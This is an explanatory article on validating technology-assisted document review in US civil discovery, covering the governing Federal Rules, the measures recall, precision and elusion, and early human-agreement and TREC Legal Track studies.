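# Validating technology-assisted document review in litigation as a precedent for certifying machine work

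## What document review in a lawsuit is and how its quality is measured

Discovery is the stage of a civil lawsuit in which each side obtains evidence from the other. Much of that evidence is now electronic, and a large company may have to search millions of emails and files to answer its opponent's requests. Document review is the part of discovery in which lawyers decide which of those documents they must hand over. For decades they did this by reading the documents, but since 2012 US courts have also allowed them to use software that ranks or classifies the documents, so that people read only a fraction of the collection and check the rest by sampling. A lawyer still signs the response, so the practice offers a precedent for certifying machine work that no person has read in full.

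### Requests, searches and signatures

A party starts the process by serving requests for production, each of which describes a kind of document, such as all messages between two named managers about a product recall. The side that asks is the requesting party, and the side that searches its own files is the producing party. Plaintiffs and defendants can both make requests, so the same company is often both in one case. A document that falls within a request is responsive, whether or not it would matter much at trial. In their survey *Information Retrieval for E-Discovery*, the computer scientists Oard and Webber (2013) conclude that a US search therefore has to aim to find every responsive document. Other countries required less at the time of the survey. In England and Wales, the duty centred on documents that a party relied on or that helped or harmed one side's case, and a German litigant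 could demand only documents that he could identify individually.

The discussion below is based on three provisions of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which govern lawsuits in US federal courts and are the model for most state rules.

Rule 26(b)(1) sets the scope of discovery. A party may obtain any nonprivileged matter that is relevant to a claim or defense and "proportional to the needs of the case". Courts judge proportionality by six factors: how important the issues are, how much money is in dispute, which side has better access to the information, what resources each side has, how much the discovery would help resolve the issues, and whether its burden or cost would exceed its likely benefit. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, a 2026 law-journal article by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, traces the present wording to amendments of 2015, which moved proportionality into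 the definition of scope. A producing party therefore has a legal ground for stopping before it has found everything if further searching would cost more than the case justifies.

Rule 34 requires a party requesting documents to describe each item or category with reasonable particularity. The producing party must produce the documents or object. Since 2015, a party that objects must also state whether it is withholding anything because of the objection. According to the rulemakers' note to that amendment, reprinted by the industry group EDRM, the party need not list the withheld documents and can instead state the limits that controlled the search, such as its date range.

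Since 1983, Rule 26(g) has required at least one lawyer for a represented party to sign every discovery response. By signing, the lawyer certifies that the response complies with the rules to the best of the signer's knowledge, information and belief, "formed after a reasonable inquiry". The present rule sets a stricter standard for initial disclosures, the basic information that each side must volunteer at the start of a case. The signer certifies that these are complete and correct, but doesn't have to certify this for responses to requests for production. A judge who finds that a lawyer signed in breach of the rule and without substantial justification must impose a sanction.

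Oard and Webber summarise the resulting duty as reasonable action at proportionate expense, with no requirement of perfection. Courts can still sanction a party for handing over too little, or for burying the responsive documents under a mass of others. The rules set no numerical standard. Ahmadia and colleagues point out that Rule 26 does not address whether a search succeeded, and that federal courts have considered the question too rarely, and in terms too specific to each case, to give lawyers a general standard. Three of the article's five authors work for Relativity, which sells review software, and so have a commercial interest in how courts answer the question, but the gap is clear from the text of the rules.

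### What the requesting party cannot see

The requesting party writes its requests without access to the files, and the producing party then searches them for its opponent. Oard and Webber describe this asymmetry as inherent in discovery. The producing party knows the collection, chooses the method, judges the results, and benefits if the other side doesn't receive the most damaging documents.

How much the requesting party learns about a missing document depends on why it is missing. If the producing party withholds a document as privileged (usually a confidential exchange between lawyer and client, or a lawyer's preparatory work), it normally lists the document in a log, and the requesting party can challenge the entry. If it withholds documents under an objection, the requesting party learns that they exist, or at least where the search stopped. But if a reviewer or program wrongly marks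 a document as not responsive, the document appears in no log or objection. The requesting party may notice a gap, such as a reply without the message that prompted it. Otherwise it has nothing to challenge, and it cannot inspect the remaining files because they include its opponent's unrelated business records and privileged advice.

Rule 26(f) requires the parties to confer before trial and present a plan to the court, and judges increasingly urge them to cooperate on search methods. If the parties cannot agree, a judge has to decide, and judges have differed in how willing they are to settle technical details. Measuring the quality of the review matters because it can give the requesting party some evidence about documents it will never see.

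### Who reads what

The oldest method is linear review, in which people read every document in the collection. Early e-discovery teams gathered the relevant employees' files and displayed them on a screen or printed them out, and junior lawyers read them one by one and tagged each as responsive or not. A more senior reviewer often rereads a portion, but the first reader's decision is final for the vast majority of documents.

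Linear review is expensive, and its cost rises in proportion to the size of the collection. Reviewers in a 2006 series of government-sponsored experiments averaged 24.7 documents an hour, with a range from 12.3 to 67.5 depending on the subject, according to figures that Oard and Webber collected. One practitioner put the industry average at 50 to 60. At 50 an hour, a collection of 100,000 documents takes 2,000 hours to read, and at the experimental average it takes about 4,000. Large collections existed before email. In a 1972 antitrust dispute between IBM and the US government, a dissenting judge marvelled at a production of 17 million pages weighing 87 tons.

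*Where the Money Goes*, a RAND Corporation study by Pace and Zakaras (2012), found that review took about 73% of the cost of producing electronic documents. The software vendor CloudNine reported when the study appeared that its data covered 57 large productions, from lawsuits and regulatory investigations, at eight Fortune 200 companies. The figure describes very large organisations at a time when courts were only beginning to approve machine-ranked review, so it should not be used to estimate costs today. It explains why lawyers looked for ways to read less. Later costs remained considerable. In *Lawson v. Spirit AeroSystems*, a Kansas case of 2020, handling 322,524 documents from start to finish cost $791,700, or roughly $2.45 each.

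Keyword search was the first way lawyers reduced the amount of reading. They list terms, such as a project name or a combination of words, and people read only the documents that match. This is a form of culling, which means removing documents before the review begins. Lawyers also cull by date, file type and the employee who held the file. Grossman and Cormack (2018), in *Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery*, estimate that even after culling, reviewers often read ten irrelevant documents for each relevant one. A larger problem is that an unknown number of the documents that failed to match are responsive, and no later step in the review can recover them because nobody opens them. Grossman and Cormack object that lawyers all too often check the quality of the reading and ignore what the culling removed, although their duty covers the whole collection.

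Technology-assisted review (TAR) goes further by having software judge or rank the documents themselves. The kind that lawyers call TAR 1.0 has three steps. First, people code a set of training documents as responsive or not, and the software infers which features distinguish the two groups. In some versions a person picks the training documents; in others the software picks the ones it is least certain about, because decisions on those improve the model most. Second, people code a control set, a random sample kept out of training, and compare their decisions with the model's to judge when further training has stopped helping and to choose a cutoff for labeling documents responsive. A more lenient cutoff catches more of the responsive documents but leaves people more to read afterwards. Third, the model labels the whole collection once. People usually read the documents it labels responsive,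 and the rest form the discard pile, which the lawyers will neither produce nor read.

In TAR 2.0, or continuous active learning, reviewers train the software as they review. They begin with a few responsive examples, which they can find with an ordinary search engine. A random sample is a poor way to begin when responsive documents are scarce. If one document in a thousand is responsive, a reviewer needs to read about 10,000 random documents to find ten. After these first examples, the software shows reviewers the documents it ranks as most likely to be responsive and updates its ranking each time they code one. At first, most of the documents they see are responsive. As fewer responsive documents remain, they see more irrelevant ones, until they decide to stop.

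People therefore read every document that a TAR 2.0 review finds, usually once. The weak point is deciding when to stop. Grossman and Cormack, who developed the method and advocate it, recommend stopping when the number of documents coded as not responsive exceeds the number coded as responsive by 1,000. A team that had found 4,500 responsive documents would stop after rejecting about 5,500, having read some 10,000 in all. Grossman and Cormack report that the rule is easy to apply and effective, but it does not estimate how many responsive documents remain unread, so the parties need a separate test for that.

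More recently, some producing parties have replaced the trained model with a language model that classifies each document from written instructions. Ahmadia and colleagues treat this as TAR with a new classifier.

### Four measures of a finished review

Lawyers and researchers describe the quality of a review with four fractions calculated from the same table of counts. Suppose a collection holds 100,000 documents, of which 5,000 are responsive. A model marks 6,000 as responsive, 4,000 of them correctly. For simplicity, the example ignores the documents that people read during training.

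| | Responsive | Not responsive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked responsive | 4,000 | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| Discard pile | 1,000 | 93,000 | 94,000 |
| Whole collection | 5,000 | 95,000 | 100,000 |

Recall is the share of all responsive documents that the review finds. A review that finds 4,000 of 5,000 responsive documents has 80% recall. This measure matters most to the requesting party, which will never receive the other 20%.

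Precision is the share of the documents marked responsive that are actually responsive, here 4,000 out of 6,000, or about 67%. If people then read the 6,000, low precision mainly wastes the producing party's time, because its reviewers can remove the 2,000 mistakes before handing anything over. If the producing party hands over the 6,000 unread, it wastes the requesting party's time instead.

Prevalence, also called richness, is the share of documents in the collection that are responsive. If 5,000 of 100,000 documents are responsive, prevalence is 5%. It does not depend on how well the review is done.

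The elusion rate is the share of documents in the discard pile that are responsive. In this example, it is 1,000 out of 94,000, or about 1.1%. Practitioners estimate it by reading a random sample of the discard pile, which is called an elusion test.

Recall and precision must be reported together. A producing party that marked all 100,000 documents as responsive, when only 5,000 were, would reach 100% recall but only 5% precision, and its opponent would receive every irrelevant document. One that marked only ten documents, all correctly, would have 100% precision but 0.2% recall. A court can impose sanctions both for producing too many irrelevant documents and for failing to produce responsive ones.

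A fifth measure, accuracy, is the share of all decisions that were right. It is familiar from other fields but misleads badly in document review. The review in the table correctly included 4,000 documents and correctly left out 93,000, so its accuracy is 97,000 out of 100,000, or 97%. A review that marked no documents as responsive would be wrong about the 5,000 responsive documents and right about the other 95,000, so its accuracy would be 95%. Because irrelevant documents dominate the count, the two scores differ by only two percentage points, even though the first review found four-fifths of the responsive documents and the second found none. The distortion gets worse as prevalence falls. If only 100 of the 100,000 documents were responsive, a review that found none of them would have an accuracy of 99.9%.

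The elusion rate can mislead for a similar reason. In the table, an elusion rate of 1.1% corresponds to 1,000 missed documents, a fifth of all the responsive ones, although the rate sounds like that of a near-complete search. Suppose instead that the collection held only 1,500 responsive documents, and that the review again marked 6,000 documents but found just 500 of the responsive ones. The discard pile would still hold 1,000 responsive documents among 94,000, so the elusion rate would still be about 1.1%, but recall would be 33% instead of 80%. To tell the two reviews apart, a reader also needs to know how many responsive documents each one found.

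These measures apply to human review as well as to software. Grossman and Cormack call it a popular misconception that lawyers must master recall and precision to use TAR but can avoid them by reading everything. Reviewers miss relevant documents that they have in front of them, so a linear review has a recall too, even if nobody has measured it. Such a review leaves no unread discard pile, so the nearest equivalent of an elusion test is for a second person to reread some of the documents that the first one rejected.

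The table also gives the true number of responsive documents, which no lawyer knows in a real case. Finding the exact number would mean judging all 100,000 documents correctly, which is the work the parties are trying to avoid. In practice they read random samples and calculate estimates with a margin of error.

Even reading every document would not settle how many are responsive, because informed and careful people disagree about what is responsive. If two reviewers each pick out 100 documents from the same collection, Grossman and Cormack expect them to have no more than about 67 in common. Another expert might have filled in the table's "Responsive" column differently, and the 80% recall would then have been different for the same set of documents.

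## Early tests of human searchers and reviewers, 1985–2010

Before courts allowed software to rank documents, researchers found two weaknesses in human work. Careful reviewers disagreed with each other, and lawyers who searched for documents found far fewer than they believed they had.

### What lawyers found with a keyword search

Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, tested STAIRS, an IBM product that stored the full text of documents and let users search for combinations of words. The collection held just under 40,000 documents, roughly 350,000 pages, which a company had assembled to defend a lawsuit. Blair (1996), in *STAIRS Redux*, identified the case as a $237 million dispute between the City of San Francisco and the contractors who built the region's rapid transit system, mainly over delays and cost overruns.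 A train accident was only one of the issues, though some later summaries describe the case as being about the accident.

The two principal defense lawyers took part, with two paralegals who knew the case and the software. The lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and the paralegals turned each one into search queries. The lawyer who made the request read the results and rated each document vital, satisfactory, marginally relevant or irrelevant. The first three ratings counted as relevant. If the lawyer wanted more, the paralegal revised the query and searched again. The lawyers had said that they needed at least 75% of the relevant documents on each subject, and a search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that it had reached that level.

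Blair and Maron then had to estimate how many relevant documents the searches had missed. A random sample of the whole collection was little use, because a typical request had only 100 to 200 relevant documents among the 40,000. When they drew such a sample as a control, it contained none of the missed documents. They therefore sampled documents that partly matched the successful queries. If a query had required four terms, they collected the documents that contained only three of them, then those that contained only two, and so on, with a separate group for each combination. Four terms give 14 such groups, which do not overlap with each other or with the documents already found. They also added synonyms to the original terms. They mixed random samples from these groups into the lawyers' ordinary reading, so that the lawyers judged them without knowing where they came from.

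Blair and Maron calculated results for 40 of the requests and used the other 11 to check their sampling and look for bias in the judgments. Precision averaged 79%. Recall averaged 20%, ranging from 2.8% to 78.7%, although the lawyers had believed they were finding more than 75% of the relevant documents.

The 20% figure is an upper limit, because any relevant documents outside the sampled near-miss groups would lower it. Suppose a search found 40 relevant documents and the samples implied another 160 in the near-miss groups. Recall would be 40 out of 200, or 20%. Another 100 relevant documents outside those groups would bring it down to 13%. Blair concluded that an evaluator who looks less hard for missed documents will report a higher recall. IBM claimed that its internal studies had shown recall of 80% to 90%, and the company that commissioned the test also stood to gain from a good result.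 The company's apparent command of the documents had helped persuade the city to settle shortly before the test, and it had other lawsuits pending.

Recall was low mainly because many relevant documents did not contain the words the lawyers searched for. The lawyers searched for "accident", but people who might have been to blame wrote of an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty", and the minutes of one meeting opened with the remark that everyone knew why they were there. For another request, the searchers used three key terms, and Blair and Maron later found 26 more that led to relevant documents. They spent a 40-hour week tracing the different names for one device and stopped only because they ran out of time.

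Narrowing a search made it miss more relevant documents. Some single terms matched more than 10,000 documents, so the searchers required several terms at once. The search then finds a relevant document only if the searcher thinks of every term and the document contains them all. In Blair and Maron's two-term example, the searcher has a 60% chance of choosing the first term, which appears in 70% of the relevant documents, and a 50% chance of choosing the second, which appears in 60%. The chance of retrieving a given relevant document is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6, or about 13%. With five terms and 70% for all ten factors, it is less than 3%. The calculation probably overstates the loss, because it treats the factors as independent and terms on the same subject tend to occur together. It also covers only one query, and the searchers ran many for each request.

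The lawyers could not tell from their results how many relevant documents they had missed, because they saw only the documents they received, about four in five of which were relevant. Blair compared their position with the information scientist Don Swanson's "fallacy of abundance", in which a searcher who finds plenty of material assumes that little remains hidden. Blair and Maron tested whether the lawyers were mistaking precision for recall. Searches that the lawyers approved without revision had higher precision, 85.4% against 79.0% overall, but the difference was not statistically significant. The paralegals were not to blame for the low recall. When a lawyer repeated five of the searches at the terminal, average recall was 15.2%, against 10.7% for the paralegals, and that difference was not significant either.

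The computer scientist Salton (1986), in a passage that Blair quotes, replied that such performance was typical of working retrieval systems and even represented a high order of effectiveness. This defends STAIRS in comparison with other software, but it doesn't explain the gap between what the lawyers thought they had and what they actually had.

The study tested searching and provides much less evidence about how well lawyers review documents. Blair and Maron scored the searches against the lawyers' own judgments. They sent the lawyers some sets of documents more than once, and the judgments barely changed. The lawyers moved a few documents to a lower category, but according to Blair none crossed the line between relevant and irrelevant. This shows that a lead lawyer who knows a case well can be consistent with himself. It does not show whether a second lawyer would have agreed, because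 only the lawyer who wrote a request judged its results.

There are other reasons not to treat 20% as the recall of a linear review. The lawyers were looking for documents useful to their own defense, but a producing party must find what its opponent has asked for. The four searchers had also spent a year choosing the 40,000 documents from a larger set, and nobody measured what they left out. Blair thought their familiarity with the collection helped them, which would make 20% a best case for searches of this kind.

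The finding applies most directly to culling documents by keyword, which was still normal 25 years later. *Evaluation of Information Retrieval for E-Discovery* (Oard, Baron and colleagues, 2010) described lawyers who directed searches with keywords they had "dreamed up unilaterally".

### How far trained assessors agree

The evidence on how well people review documents came from outside the law. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), in which research groups test search systems on the same document collections and questions. Assessors read documents and decide which are relevant to each question, and the organizers score every system against those decisions. If assessors disagree, the scores might depend mostly on who read the documents.

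Voorhees (2000), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, measured how much assessors agree on which documents are relevant. For the questions used in the fourth TREC, she compared a primary assessor's decisions with those of two others who judged independently. Fourteen assessors took part in all, according to a NIST presentation of the experiment. She measured agreement by overlap, the number of documents that both assessors call relevant divided by the number that at least one of them does, so two identical selections have an overlap of 1. For pairs of assessors, she found overlaps between 0.42 and 0.49.

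Overlap is a strict measure because it divides the documents both reviewers chose by all the documents either chose. Grossman and Cormack's two reviewers each chose 100 documents and had 67 in common, so together they chose 133. Their overlap is 67 out of 133, or 0.50, just above Voorhees's range of 0.42 to 0.49. When two assessors choose the same number of documents, an overlap in that range means that each chose between 59% and 66% of what the other chose. If a court treated one assessor's decisions as the truth, it would put the other's recall at that level, even though both were equally trained and had read the same documents.

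Voorhees then scored the systems against each set of decisions and compared the resulting rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and –1 when one is the reverse of the other. The average was 0.938, so changing the assessor reversed the order of only about 3% of the pairs of systems. The result held for other sets of questions, other measures of effectiveness, and judgments made by groups. *Variations in Relevance Judgments* (2025) reports a repeat of the study on a more recent collection, which found a correlation of 0.897 despite an overlap of only 0.15. That paper lists lower figures for Voorhees's own study, an overlap of 0.36 and a correlation of 0.890, but they lead to the same conclusion.

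Rankings can stay stable despite this much disagreement because the same assessor judges every system. A strict assessor lowers most of the scores together and leaves their order much the same. But the scores change, and according to another NIST presentation, an absolute score is not meaningful on its own. The finding is therefore less useful in a lawsuit, where the producing party usually has a single finished review and nothing to rank it against. Its opponent wants to know how much that review missed.

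### The Verizon review, repeated

Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot (2010), in *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery*, measured disagreement among people doing real legal review and then compared software with them. They used documents that the US Department of Justice had requested to examine how Verizon's purchase of the telephone company MCI would affect competition. Verizon gathered 2.3 million documents from 83 employees and, after removing duplicates, had about 1.6 million to review. Over about four months, 225 attorneys worked on them seven days a week, 16 hours a day. The review cost $13.6 million, or about $8.50 a document, and Verizon handed over 176,440 items.

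About two years later, the researchers drew a random sample of 5,000 documents from this review. Two new teams, A and B, each with five reviewers experienced in the subject, read all 5,000 without knowing the original decisions. Two vendors also ran their classification software, Systems C and D, on the 1.8 million documents that the researchers could extract from the database. The researchers did not disclose which system belonged to which vendor.

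The table compares each result with the original review. Recall and precision are calculated as if the original decisions were correct, though Roitblat and colleagues warned that they could not claim this. The last row shows a hypothetical review that marks nothing as responsive.

| | Marked responsive | Same decision as original | Recall against original | Precision against original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
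| Team A | 24.2% | 75.6% | 48.8% | 19.7% |
| Team B | 28.8% | 72.0% | 53.9% | 18.3% |
| System C | 16.0% | 83.2% | 45.8% | 27.1% |
| System D | 16.9% | 83.6% | 52.7% | 29.5% |
| Mark nothing | 0% | 90.2% | 0% | none |

The new human teams each recovered only about half of the documents that the original attorneys had marked responsive, and marked far more documents overall. Teams A and B made the same decision on 70.3% of the sample, but two teams marking documents responsive at their rates would agree on about 61% by chance. Their overlap was 0.28, well below the range that Voorhees had found. Other studies of legal reviewers, including TREC's own legal experiments, had similar results. Barnett and Godjevac (2011), who worked for the software company Autonomy, compared seven groups of reviewers on the same documents and found low agreement, with no group clearly better than the rest.

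The software's lead in the second column is weaker evidence than it looks, because that measure has the same defect as accuracy when prevalence is low. Here, a review that marked no documents as relevant would score higher than the teams and the software. Roitblat and colleagues recognised this problem and also used measures that correct for it, including Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance. The systems still did at least as well as the teams. They were more precise, choosing fewer documents that the original attorneys had rejected while finding a broadly similar share of those the attorneys had accepted.

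The researchers concluded that the systems were at least as accurate as the human teams "on every measure", but their recall figures don't quite support this. System C recovered 45.8% of the original responsive documents, less than either team, and System D recovered less than Team B. The sample is small enough that chance could explain the gap between System C and Team A, but the eight-point gap between System C and Team B is harder to attribute to chance.

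The researchers disclosed a further flaw in the comparison. One of the two systems based its decisions partly on the work of Teams A and B, after Oot, a senior Verizon litigator and one of the paper's three authors, had settled the teams' disagreements. The researchers therefore compared the systems and the teams only with the original review, not with each other. Roitblat's company, OrcaTec, was a vendor in the field.

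### Why agreement is not correctness

Oot decided each of the 1,487 documents on which Teams A and B had disagreed, without seeing the original review's answer. The combined result marked 955 documents in the sample as responsive, against 488 in the original review, and only 216 documents were on both lists. The recall of each review therefore depends heavily on which standard is used. If the original review was right, the combined team found 216 of 488 responsive documents, a recall of 44%. If the combined team was right, the original review, which cost $13.6 million, found 216 of 955, a recall of 23%. The data are not enough to determine which was closer to the truth. The later review had fewer people and a senior lawyer to resolve disagreements, but it took place two years afterwards and without the pressure of the actual request.

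High agreement between two reviewers doesn't show that they are right, because they can share a mistake. If both believe that a project's code name has nothing to do with the request, they will both reject every document that uses it. Low agreement doesn't mean that both are bad, since tired reviewers make random slips. Roitblat and colleagues pointed out that software usually makes the same decision about the same text every time. A consistent classifier can therefore match an erratic review more closely than a second erratic review would, even if its criteria for relevance are no better.

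Some of the disagreement among reviewers reflects judgment rather than error. Lawyers who served as authorities for the 2008 TREC experiments observed that they judge responsiveness differently for different opponents, and at different times in the same case. They concluded that no one could fully automate document review. Roitblat and colleagues answered that software can learn a consistent inclination from examples as easily as anything else. Their answer is probably right, but a system that learns from the producing party's lawyers will also learn how narrowly those lawyers read the request.

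### "As good as people" becomes the test

With no agreed set of correct answers to measure against, Roitblat and colleagues asked whether software could reproduce an earlier review as well as a second team of people did. Rule 26(g) requires a reasonable inquiry, and lawyers already treated having people read each document as reasonable. If software did as well as the second team, they argued, using it should count as reasonable too, other things being equal. OrcaTec's *Computer Assisted Document Categorization in eDiscovery* (2010), a blog post by Roitblat, extended the argument to any system that does as well as human review.

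The argument gave software a standard it could meet. Its weak premise is that human review was good enough to begin with. Roitblat and colleagues took that from common practice, although their own results gave reasons to doubt it. The standard also depends on which reviewers are chosen for comparison. A system that matched the original review on 74% of documents would have agreed with it more often than Team B did but less often than Team A. A system could also pass while missing about half of the documents that the original attorneys had marked responsive, because both human teams missed about half of them too.

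## The TREC Legal Track and related experiments, 2006–2016

The Verizon comparison covered one company's files and two software systems. To test whether its result held more widely, researchers needed public documents, several competing teams, and common scoring rules. TREC, which NIST had run since 1992, provided these through its Legal Track from 2006 to 2011 and its Total Recall Track in 2015 and 2016.

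Nobody can judge millions of documents for every topic, TREC's term for a search question. The usual solution was pooling, in which assessors read the 100 or so documents that each team ranked highest and the organizers counted everything else as irrelevant. Pooling suits web search, where the user looks only at the first results. In a lawsuit, however, the producing party has to find nearly every relevant document, and Oard and colleagues, several of whom ran the Legal Track, report that pools of this depth missed too many.

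### Tobacco records and negotiated keywords

The first collection held 6,910,192 records that tobacco companies had released under a settlement with US states. Most were scanned paper, and the teams spent much of their effort coping with errors in the scanned text.

Lawyers wrote fictional complaints and requests for production for the track, and the requests served as topics. *Overview of the TREC 2008 Legal Track* (Oard, Hedin and colleagues, 2008) describes three complaints written that year by members of the Sedona Conference, a nonprofit group of lawyers that develops e-discovery practice. One concerned a worker's death, another a trade investigation in Asia, and the third a shareholder suit over a tobacco company's advertising.

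The organizers also wanted to compare the software with a good keyword search, so two lawyers negotiated a query for each request. One request sought scientific studies linking health effects to indoor air quality. The defendant's lawyer proposed retrieving documents in which "health effect" appeared within ten words of "air quality". The plaintiff's lawyer wanted any document that contained a word such as "study" or "research" and mentioned either air quality or health. They settled on documents that contained one of those research words and had "air quality" within 15 words of "health". This process was more careful than ordinary practice, in which one side chose the keywords alone.

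The negotiated queries still missed most of the relevant documents. In 2007, they found on average no more than 22% of them, close to Blair and Maron's figure from two decades earlier, and their precision was 29%. But when the organizers compared results of the same size, no system that ranked documents beat the negotiated queries on average. In 2006, a skilled person searching interactively had beaten both the queries and the ranking systems, despite being allowed to submit only 100 documents per topic.

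The 2008 topics were broader, and seven of ten teams achieved higher recall than the negotiated queries with the same number of documents. That year, each team also had to decide where to cut off its own ranked list. The organizers scored the choice with F1, a single figure that combines recall and precision:

F1 = 2 ÷ (1/recall + 1/precision)

F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, which lies closer to the lower of the two. A review with 40% recall and 60% precision has an F1 of 48%, and a review can score well only if both are high. The best average F1 in 2008 was about 20%. The systems had become better at ranking documents but were poor at judging how far down the list to go.

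### One lawyer decides what is relevant

In 2008, the organizers redesigned another part of the track, the Interactive task, to look more like a real review. For each request, they appointed a lawyer as the Topic Authority to play the senior attorney who would have to sign the response. This lawyer could weigh tactics as well as relevance, such as whether a narrow reading would invite a challenge from the other side. The teams played outside companies hired by the attorney. Each team could question the Topic Authority for up to ten hours, and then had to label every document in the collection as relevant or not.

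This let the organizers avoid deciding whose reading of a request was correct. A team's score measured how closely the team reproduced one lawyer's reading, which is also what a review company does for its client. It did not measure whether an opponent or a judge would have accepted that reading.

| | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | 6,910,192 tobacco records | 569,034 Enron email messages | 455,449 Enron email messages |
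| Requests | 3 | 7 | 4, including one for privileged documents |
| Teams | 4 | 11 | 12 |
| First assessors | Volunteers | Volunteers and review companies | Review companies |

The Enron messages came from about 150 employees of the bankrupt energy company, whose files a federal regulator had made public. Hedin, Tomlinson and colleagues (2009), in *Overview of the TREC 2009 Legal Track*, explain that they built a new version of the collection because the one most researchers used had no attachments. They also disclose that Hedin worked for H5, a company that competed in the task, but took no part in its entry.

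The organizers scored the teams using a stratified sample. They grouped the documents by the teams' answers and sampled each group separately. With five teams there were up to 32 groups, one for each possible combination of yes and no, from documents every team marked relevant to documents every team rejected. The last group was by far the largest, often 90% or more of the collection. The organizers sampled it more thinly than the rest and gave each sampled document more weight to compensate. Unlike pooling, this method let them estimate how many relevant documents every team had missed.

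Assessors then judged the sample, using guidelines based on the Topic Authority's answers to the teams. The teams could see these decisions and appeal any they thought departed from the Topic Authority's guidance. The Topic Authority made the final ruling on appeals.

The teams' scores varied widely. For a 2008 request about cigarette marketing in shops, the organizers estimated that 786,862 records were relevant. All four teams had precision above 70%, but one had 62% recall and the others were below 20%. The team with 62% recall had spent the most time with the Topic Authority, which suggested that talking to the lawyer mattered, but four teams were too few to establish this. In 2010, the organizers found no significant correlation between minutes of consultation and F1. They did find one between F1 and the number of documents that a team's own people had read (coefficient 0.72). This correlation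 is weaker evidence than it appears, because one team submitted six of the 22 sets of results and its people had read the same documents for several of them.

In 2009, six of 24 submissions reached an F1 of at least 70%. The 2010 results were lower. *Overview of the TREC 2010 Legal Track* (Cormack, Grossman and colleagues, 2010) reports that for two of the four requests, on oil and gas drilling and on responses to spills, no team found more than a quarter of the relevant messages. The largest submission for the drilling request had 40 times as many messages as the smallest, although both teams could question the same lawyer. The best result that year, for a request about lobbying, was 80% recall with 58% precision.

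### What appeals did to the scores

The first assessors made 13,500 decisions in 2008, and the teams appealed 966 of them. The Topic Authorities sided with the appealing team on 762 (79%). Scores for recall, precision and F1 generally rose as a result, but the order of the teams by F1 did not change.

A few corrections could have a large effect on estimated recall. For the 2010 lobbying request, all the teams had rejected the same 411,961 messages, and the organizers sampled 2,750 of them, so each sampled message represented about 150. The first assessors marked 40 of the sampled messages relevant, which implied that the teams had all missed about 6,000 relevant messages. After the Topic Authority reviewed the disputed decisions, only seven remained relevant, which implied about 1,050. The best team had found roughly 9,700 relevant messages, or 80% of the final estimated total. If the original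 40 had stood and nothing else had changed, its recall would have been about 57%.

Assessors' mistakes matter most when few documents are relevant. If assessors wrongly accept one irrelevant document in 500 from a collection of seven million, they overestimate the number of relevant documents by about 14,000. Even without mistakes, a few sampled documents can account for much of the estimate, as happened with the 2010 request about oil spills. The organizers estimated that 575 messages were relevant, and about 356 of those came from three sampled messages that every team had rejected. The best team's estimated recall was 20%, with a margin of error from 6% to 34%.

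In earlier years, teams had submitted written reasons for their appeals, and some participants argued that these could sway the Topic Authority. In 2010 the organizers made the appeals blind, so that the Topic Authority saw neither the arguments nor the first decision and did not know which documents a team had appealed. The share of appealed decisions overturned fell to 38%. Cormack and colleagues suggested that without written reasons the lawyers deciding the appeals might have overlooked important details in the documents. The written reasons might also have persuaded earlier Topic Authorities to accept doubtful claims. The experiment could not separate the two explanations, so it is unclear how many of the earlier reversals corrected real mistakes.

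The Topic Authorities also checked 884 messages that nobody had appealed, and changed the decision on 214, or 24%. The organizers deliberately included many doubtful cases, so this is not a general error rate. The lawyers overturned about half of the decisions where two assessments of the same message had conflicted, but only 4 of 110 where every team and the assessor had called the message irrelevant. Still, they found errors that appeals alone would have missed, because teams had not noticed them or had not bothered to appeal.

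The 2010 organizers also had the same review company judge 2,769 messages twice. The two judgments matched on 91% of the messages, but most messages were obviously irrelevant, and the overlap, the measure Voorhees had used, was only 50%. The oil spill request, which had the fewest relevant messages, had the highest agreement (96%) and the lowest overlap (31%).

### Software that estimated its own recall

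Another 2010 experiment, the Learning task, tested whether software could indicate when to stop reviewing documents. Eight teams received examples that people had coded as relevant or not, ranked all 685,592 documents for each of eight requests, and estimated the probability that each document was relevant. Adding up these probabilities over any part of the ranking gives an estimate of the number of relevant documents in it, and therefore of recall.

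The best system, from Xerox's European research center, found an average of 50% of the relevant documents in the first 20,000, which was 3% of the collection. To find 84%, a reviewer would have had to read the top 30%. Xerox's estimate of its recall at 20,000 documents was close, at 52%, but other teams' estimates were far off. Democritus University of Thrace submitted three versions with identical rankings and an actual recall of 30% at 20,000 documents, but estimated their recall at 43%, 70% and 87%. Another team estimated 8% for a version whose actual recall was 43%.

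A lawyer who relied on these estimates could have stopped much too early or kept reading long after it was useful. Cormack and colleagues concluded that the systems of the time were particularly poor at estimation. An independent sample was therefore necessary even when the ranking was good. *Overview of the TREC 2011 Legal Track* (Grossman, Cormack and colleagues, 2011) covers the following year's experiments, the track's last.

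### Software-assisted teams against human assessors

None of the teams in the Legal Track reviewed a whole collection by hand. Oard and colleagues suggested adding such a team for comparison, but TREC never did. In *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, Grossman and Cormack (2011) used the first assessors as a substitute. These assessors were law students and lawyers employed by professional review companies. Grossman and Cormack used their decisions on the 2009 samples to estimate how well the assessors would have done if they had read every document, treating the Topic Authorities' final decisions, after appeals, as correct.

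They compared the assessors with five submissions from two teams. The University of Waterloo team, which included Cormack, used machine learning and interactive searching on four requests. For the fifth, H5 used detailed search rules that people wrote and refined. The term "technology-assisted" covered both of these quite different methods. The people on these teams read an average of 1.9% of the collection.

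| Request | Team | Team: recall / precision / F1 | Assessors: recall / precision / F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepaid commodity deals | Waterloo | 77.8% / 91.2% / 84.0% | 75.6% / 5.0% / 9.5% |
| Transactions under an accounting rule | Waterloo | 67.3% / 88.4% / 76.4% | 79.9% / 26.7% / 40.0% |
| Financial forecasts | Waterloo | 86.5% / 69.2% / 76.9% | 25.2% / 12.5% / 16.7% |
| Destroying or keeping documents | H5 | 76.2% / 84.4% / 80.1% | 36.9% / 25.5% / 30.2% |
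| Football and gambling | Waterloo | 76.1% / 90.7% / 82.8% | 79.0% / 89.0% / 83.7% |
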